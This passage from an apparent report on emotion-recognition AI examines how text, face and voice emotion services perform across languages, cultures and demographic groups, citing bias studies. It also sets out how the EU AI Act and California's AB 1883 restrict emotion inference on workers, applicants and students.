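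Both approaches can fail on messages that mix languages. A customer in Warsaw might write, "Great customer service, czekam już trzy tygodnie", where the Polish means "I've been waiting for three weeks". Google's service takes one language code per request and detects the language if the request doesn't include one. If it treated this message as English, it would score the sarcastic praise and might miss the complaint.

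### Scores for text in 28 languages

Africa and Asia have more than 4,000 languages, but few of these have emotion-labelled text, according to *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which describes a public competition on emotion detection. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *BRIGHTER*, collected nearly 100,000 texts in 28 languages and had fluent speakers label the emotions they perceived. They then tested two kinds of model. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model, received eight examples with each request. LaBSE, a multilingual network, had no emotion training in the language tested and usually learned from related languages instead. The table gives the F1 for some of the languages, averaged over the emotions:

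| Language | Qwen2.5-72B | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 79.7% | 69.8% |
| Russian | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| Latin American Spanish | 72.3% | 54.6% |
| German | 59.2% | 42.5% |
| English | 55.7% | 36.7% |
| Chinese | 55.2% | 45.3% |
| Hausa | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| Swahili | 27.4% | 21.7% |
| Yoruba | 25.0% | 11.6% |
| isiZulu | 22.0% | 18.2% |
| Emakhuwa | 20.4% | 9.7% |

Qwen's high score for Hindi doesn't mean that it is better at Hindi than at English, because the texts differ between languages. Most of the Hindi texts are sentences that people wrote specifically to express emotion, and nearly 80% of the Hindi texts in the test have a single label. The English texts are social media posts, which often have several labels. The Yoruba texts come from the news, where emotion may be less obvious.

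Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, allows a fairer comparison because its texts are checked translations of the collection's Mozambican Portuguese texts. Qwen scored 40.4% on the Portuguese and 20.4% on the Emakhuwa. Three of the other four general models also lost roughly half their score. Some emotion may have been lost in translation, but most of the gap is probably due to how little Emakhuwa the models were trained on.

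The multilingual networks had the same weakness. One of them, mDeBERTa, scored only 10% to 12% on Igbo, Emakhuwa and Yoruba, none of which were in the text used to build it.

For such languages, translating the text first may work better than scoring the original. Belay and colleagues asked models 400 questions, such as "How would you feel if someone wears black to a wedding?", in English and in translations approved by native speakers. Both versions of the prompt named a country, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the most common answer from people there.

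| Country and language | GPT-4: English question | GPT-4: local language | Gemini 1.5 Flash: English question | Gemini 1.5 Flash: local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 54% | 29% | 51% | 51% |
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 55% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| India, Hindi | 40% | 40% | 41% | 41% |
| Germany, German | 51% | 50% | 46% | 48% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 64% | 65% | 62% | 64% |

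Using English helped GPT-4 a great deal with Amharic but made little difference in Spanish or German, and it didn't help Gemini at all. The better approach can therefore depend on both the language and the model. Both models are old by late 2026, so these results may not hold for current ones.

### Commercial text services

Few studies compare commercial services across languages. *Google Cloud vs. Azure* (2025) tested Google's and Microsoft's sentiment services on hotel reviews and tweets in Polish and English. Both services did worse on tweets than on reviews, and slightly worse in Polish than in English, mainly on tweets. Google's did better than Microsoft's on tweets in both languages. Polish is not on Google's July 2026 list of languages supported for sentiment analysis. If it was also missing when the test was run, Google's service was scoring a language that Google did not claim to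 support.

In the HAPI study, described in the section on validation, Amazon's sentiment service did better on Chinese texts than on English film reviews, but the Chinese texts may have been easier. The service from Baidu, a Chinese company, accepts English but scored near chance on the English reviews, so support for even a major language doesn't guarantee useful results.

### Speech in an unfamiliar language

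Rated speech is even scarcer than rated text. *Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) combines public recordings of emotional speech totalling about 50 hours in English, 16 hours in Mandarin, 13 minutes in German and 4 minutes in Polish. The Polish recordings contain no happy or sad speech, so nobody could use them to check a service's scores for happiness or sadness.

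Small collections also make test results imprecise. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tests models on languages absent from their emotion training, and one of its test sets has only 38 recordings. An accuracy of 70% on 38 recordings would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

*Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (Geng, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models and people on acted speech in Mandarin and German. The choices were angry, happy, neutral and sad, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The Chinese and German listeners had never learned each other's language.

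| | Mandarin speech | German speech |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Mandarin | 91.4% | 62.8% |
| Model trained on German | 52.2% | 98.9% |
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% |

Both models beat native listeners in the language they were trained on and fell well below human listeners in the other. But the speakers and recording conditions changed along with the language. All the German recordings come from one actor, so the model trained on German was tested in that language on a voice from its training data, and in Mandarin on new speakers. The falls of 29 and 47 points therefore probably overstate the effect of language alone.

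The human listeners were more consistent than the models. German listeners did slightly better on Mandarin than Chinese listeners did, although with six people in each group this could be chance. Additional fine-tuning methods raised the models' best scores in the unfamiliar language to 70.7% for German and 58.5% for Mandarin, still below the human scores.

### Pitch in tonal languages

In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words. The syllable "ma" can mean "mother" when the pitch stays high and "scold" when it falls. Speakers also use pitch to express emotion, so a model has to separate the two uses.

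In Geng and colleagues' recordings, happy speech had the highest average pitch in Mandarin, while angry speech had the highest in German. A model that learned from German to associate very high pitch with anger could mistake a happy Mandarin speaker for an angry one. The model trained on German confused anger and happiness more than people did, and it also missed much of the neutral and sad Mandarin speech. This fits the pitch explanation but doesn't prove it, since one actor's habits could have the same effect.

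Research on a related task, detecting which words a speaker stresses, gives some support. In *Do Speech Emphasis Models Generalize across Languages and Emotions?* (2026), models trained on one Romance language did almost as well on another, but accuracy dropped substantially when models were trained on Chinese and tested on Romance or Germanic languages, or the reverse. Even models trained on Chinese did relatively poorly on it, which the paper links to lower agreement between raters and to the use of pitch in Chinese both to distinguish words and to mark stress. Training on all the languages together often worked at least as well as training on one.

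### Arousal transfers better than valence

In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) used better-matched collections of English podcasts and similar Taiwanese Mandarin recordings, rated in the same way. They trained one model on about 100 hours of English and another on about 100 hours of Mandarin, then tested both on Mandarin. In preliminary tests, the English model's correlations with the human ratings were only about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin model's.

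They then trained the English model on some Mandarin. For arousal, about two hours were enough to match the model trained on 100 hours of Mandarin. With ten hours, the correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.61 for the Mandarin model. For valence, the English model needed 20 hours to match the Mandarin model, and both reached a correlation of only about 0.36.

A call centre in Taipei could therefore expect an adapted English model to be better at detecting agitated callers than at judging valence, meaning whether they were pleased or upset. The model trained on Mandarin was also weak on valence, so transfer between languages isn't the only problem. Halmai and Gosztolya suggest the underlying network may be the cause, since its makers trained it mostly on English speech.

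### Accents within English

Accents can cause similar errors within one language. Many Australians and New Zealanders end statements with a rising pitch, which people elsewhere may hear as a question. A model trained mainly on American speakers could score that rise as doubt or surprise.

Hume's earlier service let customers specify Australian, British, Indian or New Zealand English, but this setting was for transcription, so it could help the software recognise words without making the emotion scores more accurate. The comparison of six voice systems in the section on voice services used only General American speakers, so its results may not apply to callers from Glasgow or Delhi. There seems to be no published test of how a commercial emotion service performs across different English accents.

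### Do people everywhere express emotion in the same way?

Hume AI's *Are emotional expressions universal?* argues that expressions have "largely shared meanings worldwide". One of the company's studies, with more than 15,000 participants in five countries, examined vocal bursts, which are sounds such as laughs and sighs. It found that at least 21 kinds had shared emotional meanings, and that the emotions people associated with them were 79% preserved across cultures. Another study, with over 5,000 participants in six countries, found 28 facial expressions shared across the countries.

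These are large studies, and Hume AI notes that participants in the research on faces responded in their own languages, so they didn't have to use English emotion words. But a laugh is simpler than a sentence, so the 79% figure may not apply to speech. Hume AI also reports "subtle variations" between countries and says the same facial expression could convey different emotions in different cultures.

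People from different cultures may also differ in how much emotion they show. Hume AI describes an experiment in which Japanese and American participants reacted similarly to emotional videos when alone, but the Japanese participants masked their feelings when someone was watching. Psychologists call such customs display rules. If a company compared video calls from its Tokyo and Chicago offices, a lower average joy score in Tokyo could reflect a display rule instead of lower morale.

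Agreement between countries is much lower when people judge situations instead of expressions. Belay and colleagues asked at least five people in each of six countries how they would feel in each of their 400 situations, and took the most common answer as the country's label. Germany and India gave the same label for only 29% of the situations, and no two countries agreed on more than 55%.

People in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, for example, labelled leaving a restaurant without tipping "guilt", while those in Germany and the United Arab Emirates labelled it "neutral". GPT-4 answered "guilt" for all six countries, even though the prompt named the country each time. The human answers concern what people expect to feel, so they don't contradict Hume's findings about how people interpret a laugh. They matter more for text services, which often have to infer emotion from a description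 of events.

### How raters' own culture enters the scores

A model learns to reproduce its raters' judgements, including any that are specific to their culture. In Geng and colleagues' study, Chinese listeners often heard a German actor's happy speech as neutral. Suppose a vendor used such listeners to label German calls. If 100 of the calls would sound happy to German listeners, the Chinese listeners might label 40 of them neutral. A model that learned these labels perfectly would also label those 40 calls neutral.

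If the vendor then tested the model against labels from the same group of raters, the model would score 100%. The error would appear only if German listeners labelled the calls too. Adding more raters from the original raters' country would make the labels more consistent without correcting them.

Hiring raters in several countries helps, but averaging their answers can hide differences between those countries. If half the raters come from a country where a remark sounds angry and half from one where it sounds normal, the service may return 0.5 for anger everywhere. That score is too low for the first country and too high for the second. Separate scores for each country would avoid this, but the vendor would need enough ratings from each one for training and testing. Hume AI doesn't list its raters' countries on its product page.

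## Do the errors fall more heavily on some people?

Many tests have found unequal errors, although the size of the gap varies and the disadvantaged group isn't always the one people expect. One of the largest recent gaps comes from a 2025 study of text, in which a popular emotion model labelled as angry 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. The main tests on faces date from 2018 and 2019.

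### How to test for unequal error

For text, a tester can score a sentence, change one word that identifies a person, and score it again. "My son feels devastated" and "My daughter feels devastated" should get the same sadness score, so the test needs no reference labels. Any difference must come from the changed word. But the test covers only text that mentions a group, and a service could pass it and still misread messages from members of that group. A service would also pass if it got both sentences equally wrong.

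Nobody can change a person's race in a photograph while keeping everything else the same. If one group has higher anger scores, its members may have smiled less in the photographs. Testers can reduce this problem by comparing only faces with similar expressions. The result depends on how well they measured the expressions, and it doesn't show which group's scores are right.

A third method is to compare recall and false alarms between groups, which shows who is affected by the errors. Overall accuracy can hide this, as in this invented example with 100 calls from each group:

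| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry calls found | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Calm calls flagged as angry | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose a service finds 80% of angry calls and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones for each of two groups of callers. If 200 of the first group's 1,000 calls are angry, 67% of that group's flags are correct. If 50 of the second group's 1,000 calls are angry, only 30% of its flags are correct.

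This method also needs reference labels, and the raters who supply them can be biased. PsyPost's *Study finds Black children are more likely to be misperceived* describes an experiment in which 178 prospective teachers watched 72 short clips of child actors. They were more likely to wrongly see anger in Black children than in white children. If raters with this bias labelled the test data, a service that made the same mistakes would get a perfect score.

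### Basketball players' portraits

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) compared how Face++ and Microsoft's face service scored 400 official portraits of Black and white professional basketball players from the 2016–17 season. The players are all men of similar age and build, wear similar clothes and look at the camera. This similarity rules out many other explanations for a gap between the groups' scores, but it also means the results may not apply to women or older people.

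In *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, her article about the study in The Conversation, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as white players on average, and that Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. These are ratios, so the contempt scores may still have been low.

Her example of two smiling players shows how large a single difference could be. Face++ gave Darren Collison, who is Black, a smile score of 48.7 out of 100, and Gordon Hayward, who is white, 48.1. But it scored Collison 27% for anger and Hayward 0.13%. Microsoft's service rated both men as happy (93% and 98%), but also gave Collison a low score for contempt.

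Rhue then compared Black and white players with similar smiles. Face++ still scored Black players as angrier, however much they smiled. Microsoft's service scored them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as the smiles widened. A Black job applicant might therefore have needed a broader smile than a white applicant to avoid a negative score.

### Did the players really look angrier?

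Nobody knows what expressions the players intended or what they felt. Two men can smile equally widely while one lowers his eyebrows, so matching on smiles doesn't make their whole expressions the same. The smile scores in Rhue's example also came from Face++. If it measured smiles differently on Black and white faces, the matched players could have been smiling unequally.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested smile detection on ten smiling and ten non-smiling pictures of each of 80 celebrities. People can check for a smile by looking at the picture, which they can't do for anger. Microsoft's and Amazon's services were slightly more accurate for darker-skinned celebrities than for lighter-skinned ones, by 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points respectively. This suggests that detecting the smile wasn't the main problem, although the test didn't include Face++.

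The gap between men and women was larger. Amazon's service was nine points less accurate for men than for women, and Microsoft's was more than four points less accurate. Both were least accurate for lighter-skinned men, which is a reason to test every group, not only those a buyer expects to be disadvantaged.

A face's resting shape may also matter, since a neutral face can resemble an expression. Albohn and Adams (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Disentangle Counter-Intuitive and Confounded Emotion Stereotypes*, trained three models to measure this resemblance. For race, the pattern contradicted the stereotype. If that means Black men's neutral faces don't look angrier, face shape probably doesn't explain Rhue's results.

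The two services also disagreed about the same picture of Collison. One scored him 27% angry and the other 93% happy, so at least one was probably wrong if the scores mean the same thing. In Rhue's follow-up study, *The Anchoring Effect, Algorithmic Fairness, and the Limits of Information Transparency*, three commercial services and a group of people judged faces from two collections. The services' scores were highly inconsistent with each other.

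The 2018 study is good evidence that two services gave different scores to Black and white players with similar smiles, but it can't show how often either was wrong. Microsoft has since withdrawn its emotion scores.

### Children's faces

*A Comparative Analysis of Emotion-Detecting AI Systems with Respect to Algorithm Performance* (Bryant and Howard, 2019) tested eight commercial systems on 2,589 pictures from five collections of children's faces. The children were two to 17 years old. The systems were Affectiva, Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Google Vision, Kairos, Microsoft, Sighthound and Skybiometry, in the versions on sale between May and July 2018.

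Among the systems that covered all six basic emotions, Sighthound's had the highest average recall, at 62%. Microsoft's averaged 59% and Affectiva's 49%, although Affectiva reported accuracy above 90% for key emotions. Google's service had the highest average overall, but only because the researchers left out pictures of fear and disgust, which it doesn't score. Affectiva's system failed to find a face in 15% of the pictures and Kairos's in 9%, while five of the others failed in less than 1%.

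Happiness and surprise were generally the easiest emotions to recognise, and fear and sadness were among the hardest. Microsoft's service was right every time it reported fear, but it recognised fear in only 16.5% of the frightened children.

People recognised between 82% and 95% of the expressions, depending on the emotion. No system exceeded 80% on more than two of the six emotions. The comparison favours people, because the researchers kept only pictures on which most raters had recognised the intended emotion.

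The study is weaker evidence that the systems did worse on children than on adults, because Bryant and Howard took the adult results from a 2017 paper that used different pictures. Sighthound's recall was 76% on adults and 62% on children, but Microsoft's differed little between the two groups, at 61% and 59%. Sighthound's researchers wrote the 2017 paper, so the adult test may have suited their system. A fairer comparison would use adults and children photographed in the same way.

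### Names, gender and age in text

In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 8,640 short sentences that differ in the person they mention and ran them through 219 entries from 50 teams in a research competition. The entries were not commercial services, but vendors may use similar methods and training data.

For race, the researchers compared average scores for sentences with 20 common African American first names and 20 common European American ones. The table shows how many entries gave significantly higher scores to each group:

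| Score | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Sadness | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Joy | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Valence | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The differences were consistent in direction but mostly small, around 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If anger scores were spread evenly over that scale, a shift of 0.01 would move about one message in 100 across a cut-off. Such a small difference could still matter to a company that ranks staff by the sentiment of customers' comments, because a comment about Latoya could score lower than the same comment about Amanda every time.

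Between 73% and 86% of the entries, depending on the type of score, also gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one gender. Sentences about women more often received the higher joy scores, and sentences about men the higher fear scores. The average difference was at most 0.03 in the entries with a significant gap, but the largest difference for any pair of sentences was 0.34. With a difference that large, changing one word could raise an anger score from 0.45 to 0.79.

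Accuracy can also vary with the writer's gender. Thelwall (2018), in *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis*, found that sentiment analysis was somewhat less accurate on customer reviews by men than on those by women. A word-swap test would not detect this difference.

In *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old" from a community of older bloggers and replaced the word with "young". They tested 15 sentiment tools, including VADER, SentiStrength and Stanford's analyser, but none of the large cloud services. They report that the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to get a positive score than the originals.

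That figure seems to apply mainly to tools based on word lists. For tools trained on labelled examples, the researchers' statistical model multiplies the effect by 0.59, and 1.66 × 0.59 is 0.98, which is almost no effect. Individually, only four of the 15 tools were significantly more likely to score the "young" sentences as positive.

Trained tools can learn age bias from their data. Díaz and colleagues trained a classifier on more than a million tweets and found that it labelled 13.6% more sentences positive when they contained "young" instead of "old". They removed the 13,781 tweets that contained either word and retrained it, which cut the difference to 1.2%. A vendor could therefore reduce this bias by changing a small part of the training data, if it knew which words to look for.

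### Disability

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, put terms for disabled people into sentences such as "My deaf neighbour has a butterfly garden". They tested four sentiment tools, of which Google's Natural Language API is the only paid cloud service. The table gives the average change in score, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with sentences that don't mention a group:

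| Tool | Clinical terms, such as "hearing loss" | Everyday terms, such as "deaf" | Terms such as "non-disabled" | Ordinary adjectives, such as "new" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Venkit and colleagues conclude that all the tools are significantly biased against disabled people. This test only weakly supports that conclusion for Google, because ordinary adjectives lowered the score slightly more than clinical terms did. When the researchers put the terms into real Reddit and Twitter posts, Google's average score was −0.09 with clinical terms and −0.03 with ordinary adjectives, a clearer but still small difference.

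The clinical terms include "depression", which describes an unpleasant state as well as a group of people, so some of the drop for that category may be reasonable. TextBlob's score of −0.50 for "My neighbour is a blind person" is harder to defend, because the same sentence with "tall" in place of "blind" scored 0.

An earlier test, *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021), found that "blind", "autistic" and "deaf" got TextBlob's most negative scores. "Autism" did not get a negative score, so the score for text about an autistic person could depend on whether the writer used "autistic" or "autism".

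These tests measure reactions to words, so they don't show how well a service interprets a disabled person's own face or voice. Someone with facial paralysis, for example, may be unable to form the smile that raters associate with joy. A service's output could match strangers' judgement that this person looks unhappy and be wrong about their feelings every time. The same could happen to autistic people whose expressions or intonation differ from what raters expect.

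A service that depends on transcription, as Hume's earlier voice service did, could also leave people with speech disorders out of the results if the software can't process their speech. A useful test would include recordings of people with each condition and compare the scores with the speakers' own reports, or with the judgements of people who know them well.

### African American English

African American Vernacular English is a dialect with its own grammar, such as "be" for habitual actions ("I be out every Friday"). *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of the dialect. Three African American raters fluent in the dialect set the reference labels for that half, and a larger group that included them labelled the rest.

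The table compares the four most accurate models' errors on the dialect tweets with their errors on the other tweets. Dorn and colleagues don't highlight a missed-joy figure for the RoBERTa model.

| Model | False reports of anger | Missed joy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 2.8 times as common | 4.0 times |
| Latimer | 2.6 times | 3.5 times |
| RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions | 2.3 times | |
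| SpanEmo | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |

SpanEmo's average results across all emotions barely revealed the problem. Its precision was 33% on the full set and 35% on the dialect tweets, and its recall was 82% and 79%, but its rate of false anger reports rose from 25% to 60%. It reported too much anger in the dialect tweets and too much joy in the others, and these errors partly cancelled out in the averages.

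Swearing may be part of the explanation. It affected the labels given by the models and by raters who don't speak the dialect more than it affected those given by fluent raters. For joy, anger and disgust, the models' labels were also closer to those of the raters who don't speak the dialect. A vendor that used only raters who don't speak it could therefore miss much of the problem.

The study has some weaknesses. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and one or two people labelled each dialect tweet. For SpanEmo and the RoBERTa model, the researchers counted an emotion as present at a score of just 0.05, which probably increased false reports for everyone. The raters also differed between the two sets of tweets, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the fluent raters generally saw more anger than the others did, which should have reduced false reports on the dialect tweets.

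Dorn and colleagues also ran models on 2.7 million tweets and found more predicted anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). The tweets had no reference labels, so this result doesn't measure error, but a map of "public anger" based on such scores could make Black neighbourhoods look angrier.

### Have newer models narrowed the gaps?

For text, whether the newer model narrows the gap between dialects depends on how the gap is measured. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate than the older SpanEmo and made far fewer false reports of anger for speakers of both varieties. Its average false-anger rate of 12% implies roughly 7% on General American English and 20% on African American English. The difference of about 13 percentage points is smaller than SpanEmo's 35, but the ratio between the two rates is larger, so speakers of African American English get a larger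 share of the remaining false reports.

Training on more varied text helped only a little. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on material such as oral histories and community publications, reduced the ratio from 2.8 to 2.6. Both models are small by late 2026 standards, and current ones may do better.

*BTC-SAM* (2025) used language models to write new word-swap tests, then ran them on 14 sentiment models and three language models. It lists pairs of sentences that more than one sentiment model got wrong, so the problem had not gone away. But some of the swaps produce strange sentences. In one pair, the first sentence has an "elderly couple" sipping tea on a porch in "a scene reminiscent of a bygone era", and the second has a "teenager couple" doing the same. A model might score the second sentence differently because it is odd rather than because it is about teenagers.

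There is some evidence that vendors of face analysis fix what outsiders test. After studies reported large gaps between groups in how accurately Microsoft's and Amazon's services identified gender, both companies released new versions. By October 2019, Raji and colleagues found gaps of at most 0.5 percentage points between the best and worst groups on that task. Clarifai, which the earlier studies hadn't covered, had a gap of 19 points. Microsoft and Amazon still had gaps of about 29 points in estimating age, which had attracted less attention. An improvement on one task is therefore not evidence that emotion scores have improved.

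### Can a human reviewer correct the scores?

A person who checks the scores may not notice unfair ones. In Rhue's follow-up study, people labelled faces after seeing a service's scores and information about how fairly it treated different groups. They still tended to rely on the scores, especially when the emotion was hard to recognise. The study found no sign that they relied on the scores less where the service was unfair, and some evidence that the fairness information made their labels less consistent with the expressions. A recruiter who sees "anger 27%" before watching an applicant's video may therefore be more likely to see anger in it, even after a warning that the service is biased.

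## When may these scores be used on workers, applicants and students?

EU law bars employers and schools from using AI to infer the emotions of workers, job applicants or students from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. From January 1, 2027, California will bar employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions, even from emails, but its law doesn't cover applicants or students. The UK has no specific ban, although its data protection regulator has warned organisations about the technology.

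### Products in use and products that never arrived

Call centres have been buying this technology for at least two decades. According to *Spy software used in call centers* (2006), the research firm Forrester put sales of "emotion detection" to corporate call centres at $400 million a year. The software tracked the volume and pitch of a voice.

UC3M's *Analysis of legal and employment implications of automated emotion recognition systems* describes one of the best-documented cases, a Hungarian bank whose software scored the emotions of customers and employees to manage complaints, monitor call quality and make staff more efficient. ITPro's *Workplace monitoring* describes an older British trial in which employers including Deloitte and parts of the National Health Service tested a badge that estimated stress from the wearer's tone of voice. The badge was optional, and 90% of the workers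 opted in.

HireVue, the best-known vendor in hiring, sells software for video interviews. In January 2021 it announced that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments. It said that visual analysis no longer added much to its analysis of what applicants said. It continued to assess interviews automatically.

Other companies still offer to analyse applicants' expressions. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) names Imentiv AI, which offers to read candidates' emotions from their faces and voices. Hume AI markets its service for measuring vocal expression "across candidate conversations" to pick out moments for closer review. It also markets the service for coaching sales staff. These offers don't show how many employers use such services.

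Patents are even weaker evidence, because companies never commercialise most of them. The Irish Times lists patent filings by Microsoft on body language in meetings, by Amazon and Nvidia on emotion in speech, and by Meta on a device that analyses its wearer's emotions. An executive at the office company WeWork once suggested tracking moods with cameras and microphones. A prototype gave high scores to uncomfortable smiles, and the company never introduced it.

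Private Internet Access' *The Next Level of Surveillance* describes the clearest example in education, a plan by Intel and the online-teaching company Class to analyse pictures of students' faces.

### What the EU ban covers

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2, 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

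The article is short, and most of the detail comes from guidelines that the Commission published two days after the ban took effect. *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025) describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The guidelines break the ban into conditions that an employer can check one at a time.

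**Does the system infer an emotion?** Under the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban covers inferring that a person is happy but not detecting that they are smiling. Calling an emotion an "attitude" doesn't avoid the ban. Pain and fatigue count as physical states, not emotions.

A single service, such as Hume's, can return scores on both sides of this line. It can score a face for "smile" and for joy, or a voice for tiredness and for frustration. An employer that counted smiles to judge who was happy would still be inferring emotions. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* reports a warning from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, that vendors might exploit this distinction by describing their products as mere smile detectors.

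**Does it use biometric data?** Biometric data is data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice, posture or way of typing. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention it, but the Commission reads the requirement into the article from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", so that the ban and the definition have a similar scope. On this reading, the ban covers software that infers emotion from the rhythm of someone's keystrokes, but not software that infers it from the words of a text.

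The meaning of "biometric" is also in dispute. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits that condition, and the guidelines follow the AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that, under one of the Act's recitals, the term should be read in the light of the GDPR. If a court applied the GDPR's narrower definition, the ban might not cover systems that analyse a voice but cannot identify the speaker.

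**Is the person at work or in education?** The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include home offices, contractors, volunteers, staff on probation and job applicants, so a European employer could not use Hume's service to score emotions in candidates' voices. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices, for example to help agents cope with difficult callers, but not in its agents' voices.

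Most call recordings contain both the customer and the employee. The guidelines require safeguards against tracking staff when a system is aimed at customers, but they give little detail. A call centre could start by sending only the customer's audio to the service, if its telephone system records each speaker on a separate channel.

In education, the ban covers admissions and every level and type of institution. A student may choose to use a language app that reads emotions, but a school may not require it. Software may follow students' eyes during an online exam to detect cheating, but not to detect anxiety.

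**Is there a medical or safety reason?** The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers only treatment that uses a device with the EU's CE mark, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. Neither covers general monitoring for stress, burnout or depression. An employer might be allowed to measure the anxiety of someone operating dangerous machinery, but only if no less intrusive method would work. Even then, the employer may not use the results to assess that person's performance.

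The guidelines also allow one use that the Act doesn't mention. A call centre may analyse its agents' voices for their personal training, provided the results don't reach the people responsible for HR and can't affect promotion or any other part of the working relationship. A company that does this is relying on the Commission's opinion, and a court might disagree.

### Emotion recognition outside work and education

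Scoring the emotion in a customer's voice is legal under the AI Act, but the Act classes it as high-risk. Vendors of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Those who use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives July 27 as the date the amendments took effect, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for this group of systems. The postponement doesn't affect the ban on inferring emotions at work and in education. The duty to inform people is separate from the high-risk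 duties, so companies may not have more time to meet it.

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. These systems include smartwatches that detect feelings from heart rate, according to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. Under the draft, a company selling access to a multi-purpose model would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its documentation, marketing and contracts, or take on the high-risk duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. A vendor that ruled out emotion recognition in its contract but advertised it on its website would not meet the requirement for consistency.

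### California's AB 1883

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's AB 1883 on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using a "workplace surveillance tool" that uses AI to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state" on employees, or to collect data from their nervous systems. It sets no start date, so it takes effect on California's usual date, January 1, 2027.

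The definition of a surveillance tool covers any system that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than a person watching directly. Employers include private companies, labour contractors, the state and its universities, cities and school districts.

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the law as a ban on using biometric data to predict emotions. The enacted text also lists communications, so it appears to cover emails and chat messages too.

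In another respect, the law is narrower than the EU's. It defines an employee as "a person employed by an employer" and doesn't mention applicants, so it doesn't appear to stop a company from scoring a candidate's voice in an interview. In schools, it protects teachers but not students.

AB 1883 exempts work on aircraft, national security, defence and space, but only where a federal law, regulation or binding contract makes the tool reasonably necessary. Under a separate clause, the ban does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", which HR Dive reads as permission to use one for that purpose. If that is right, an employer might argue that it needs to detect angry workers to prevent violence. The law doesn't define safety or require the employer to try less intrusive methods first, as the EU guidelines do.

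The penalty is up to $500 per violation. If a company scored 200 agents and each agent counted as one violation, the maximum would be $100,000, but the law doesn't specify how to count violations. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and in court they can also seek punitive damages and legal fees.

The earlier drafts in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) would also have restricted facial recognition, stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer workers' religion or disability, and let employees sue, but legislators removed all of these provisions. The enacted text still lists "an employee" among those who may recover a penalty, which leaves the employee's own role unclear.

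The US has no equivalent of the EU's workplace ban, according to the Irish Times, though HRKatha mentions an Illinois law that limits AI analysis of video interviews.

### One agent under both laws

Suppose a company has customer service offices in Dublin and Sacramento. It buys software that scores each agent's outgoing emails for anger, and managers use the scores in performance reviews.

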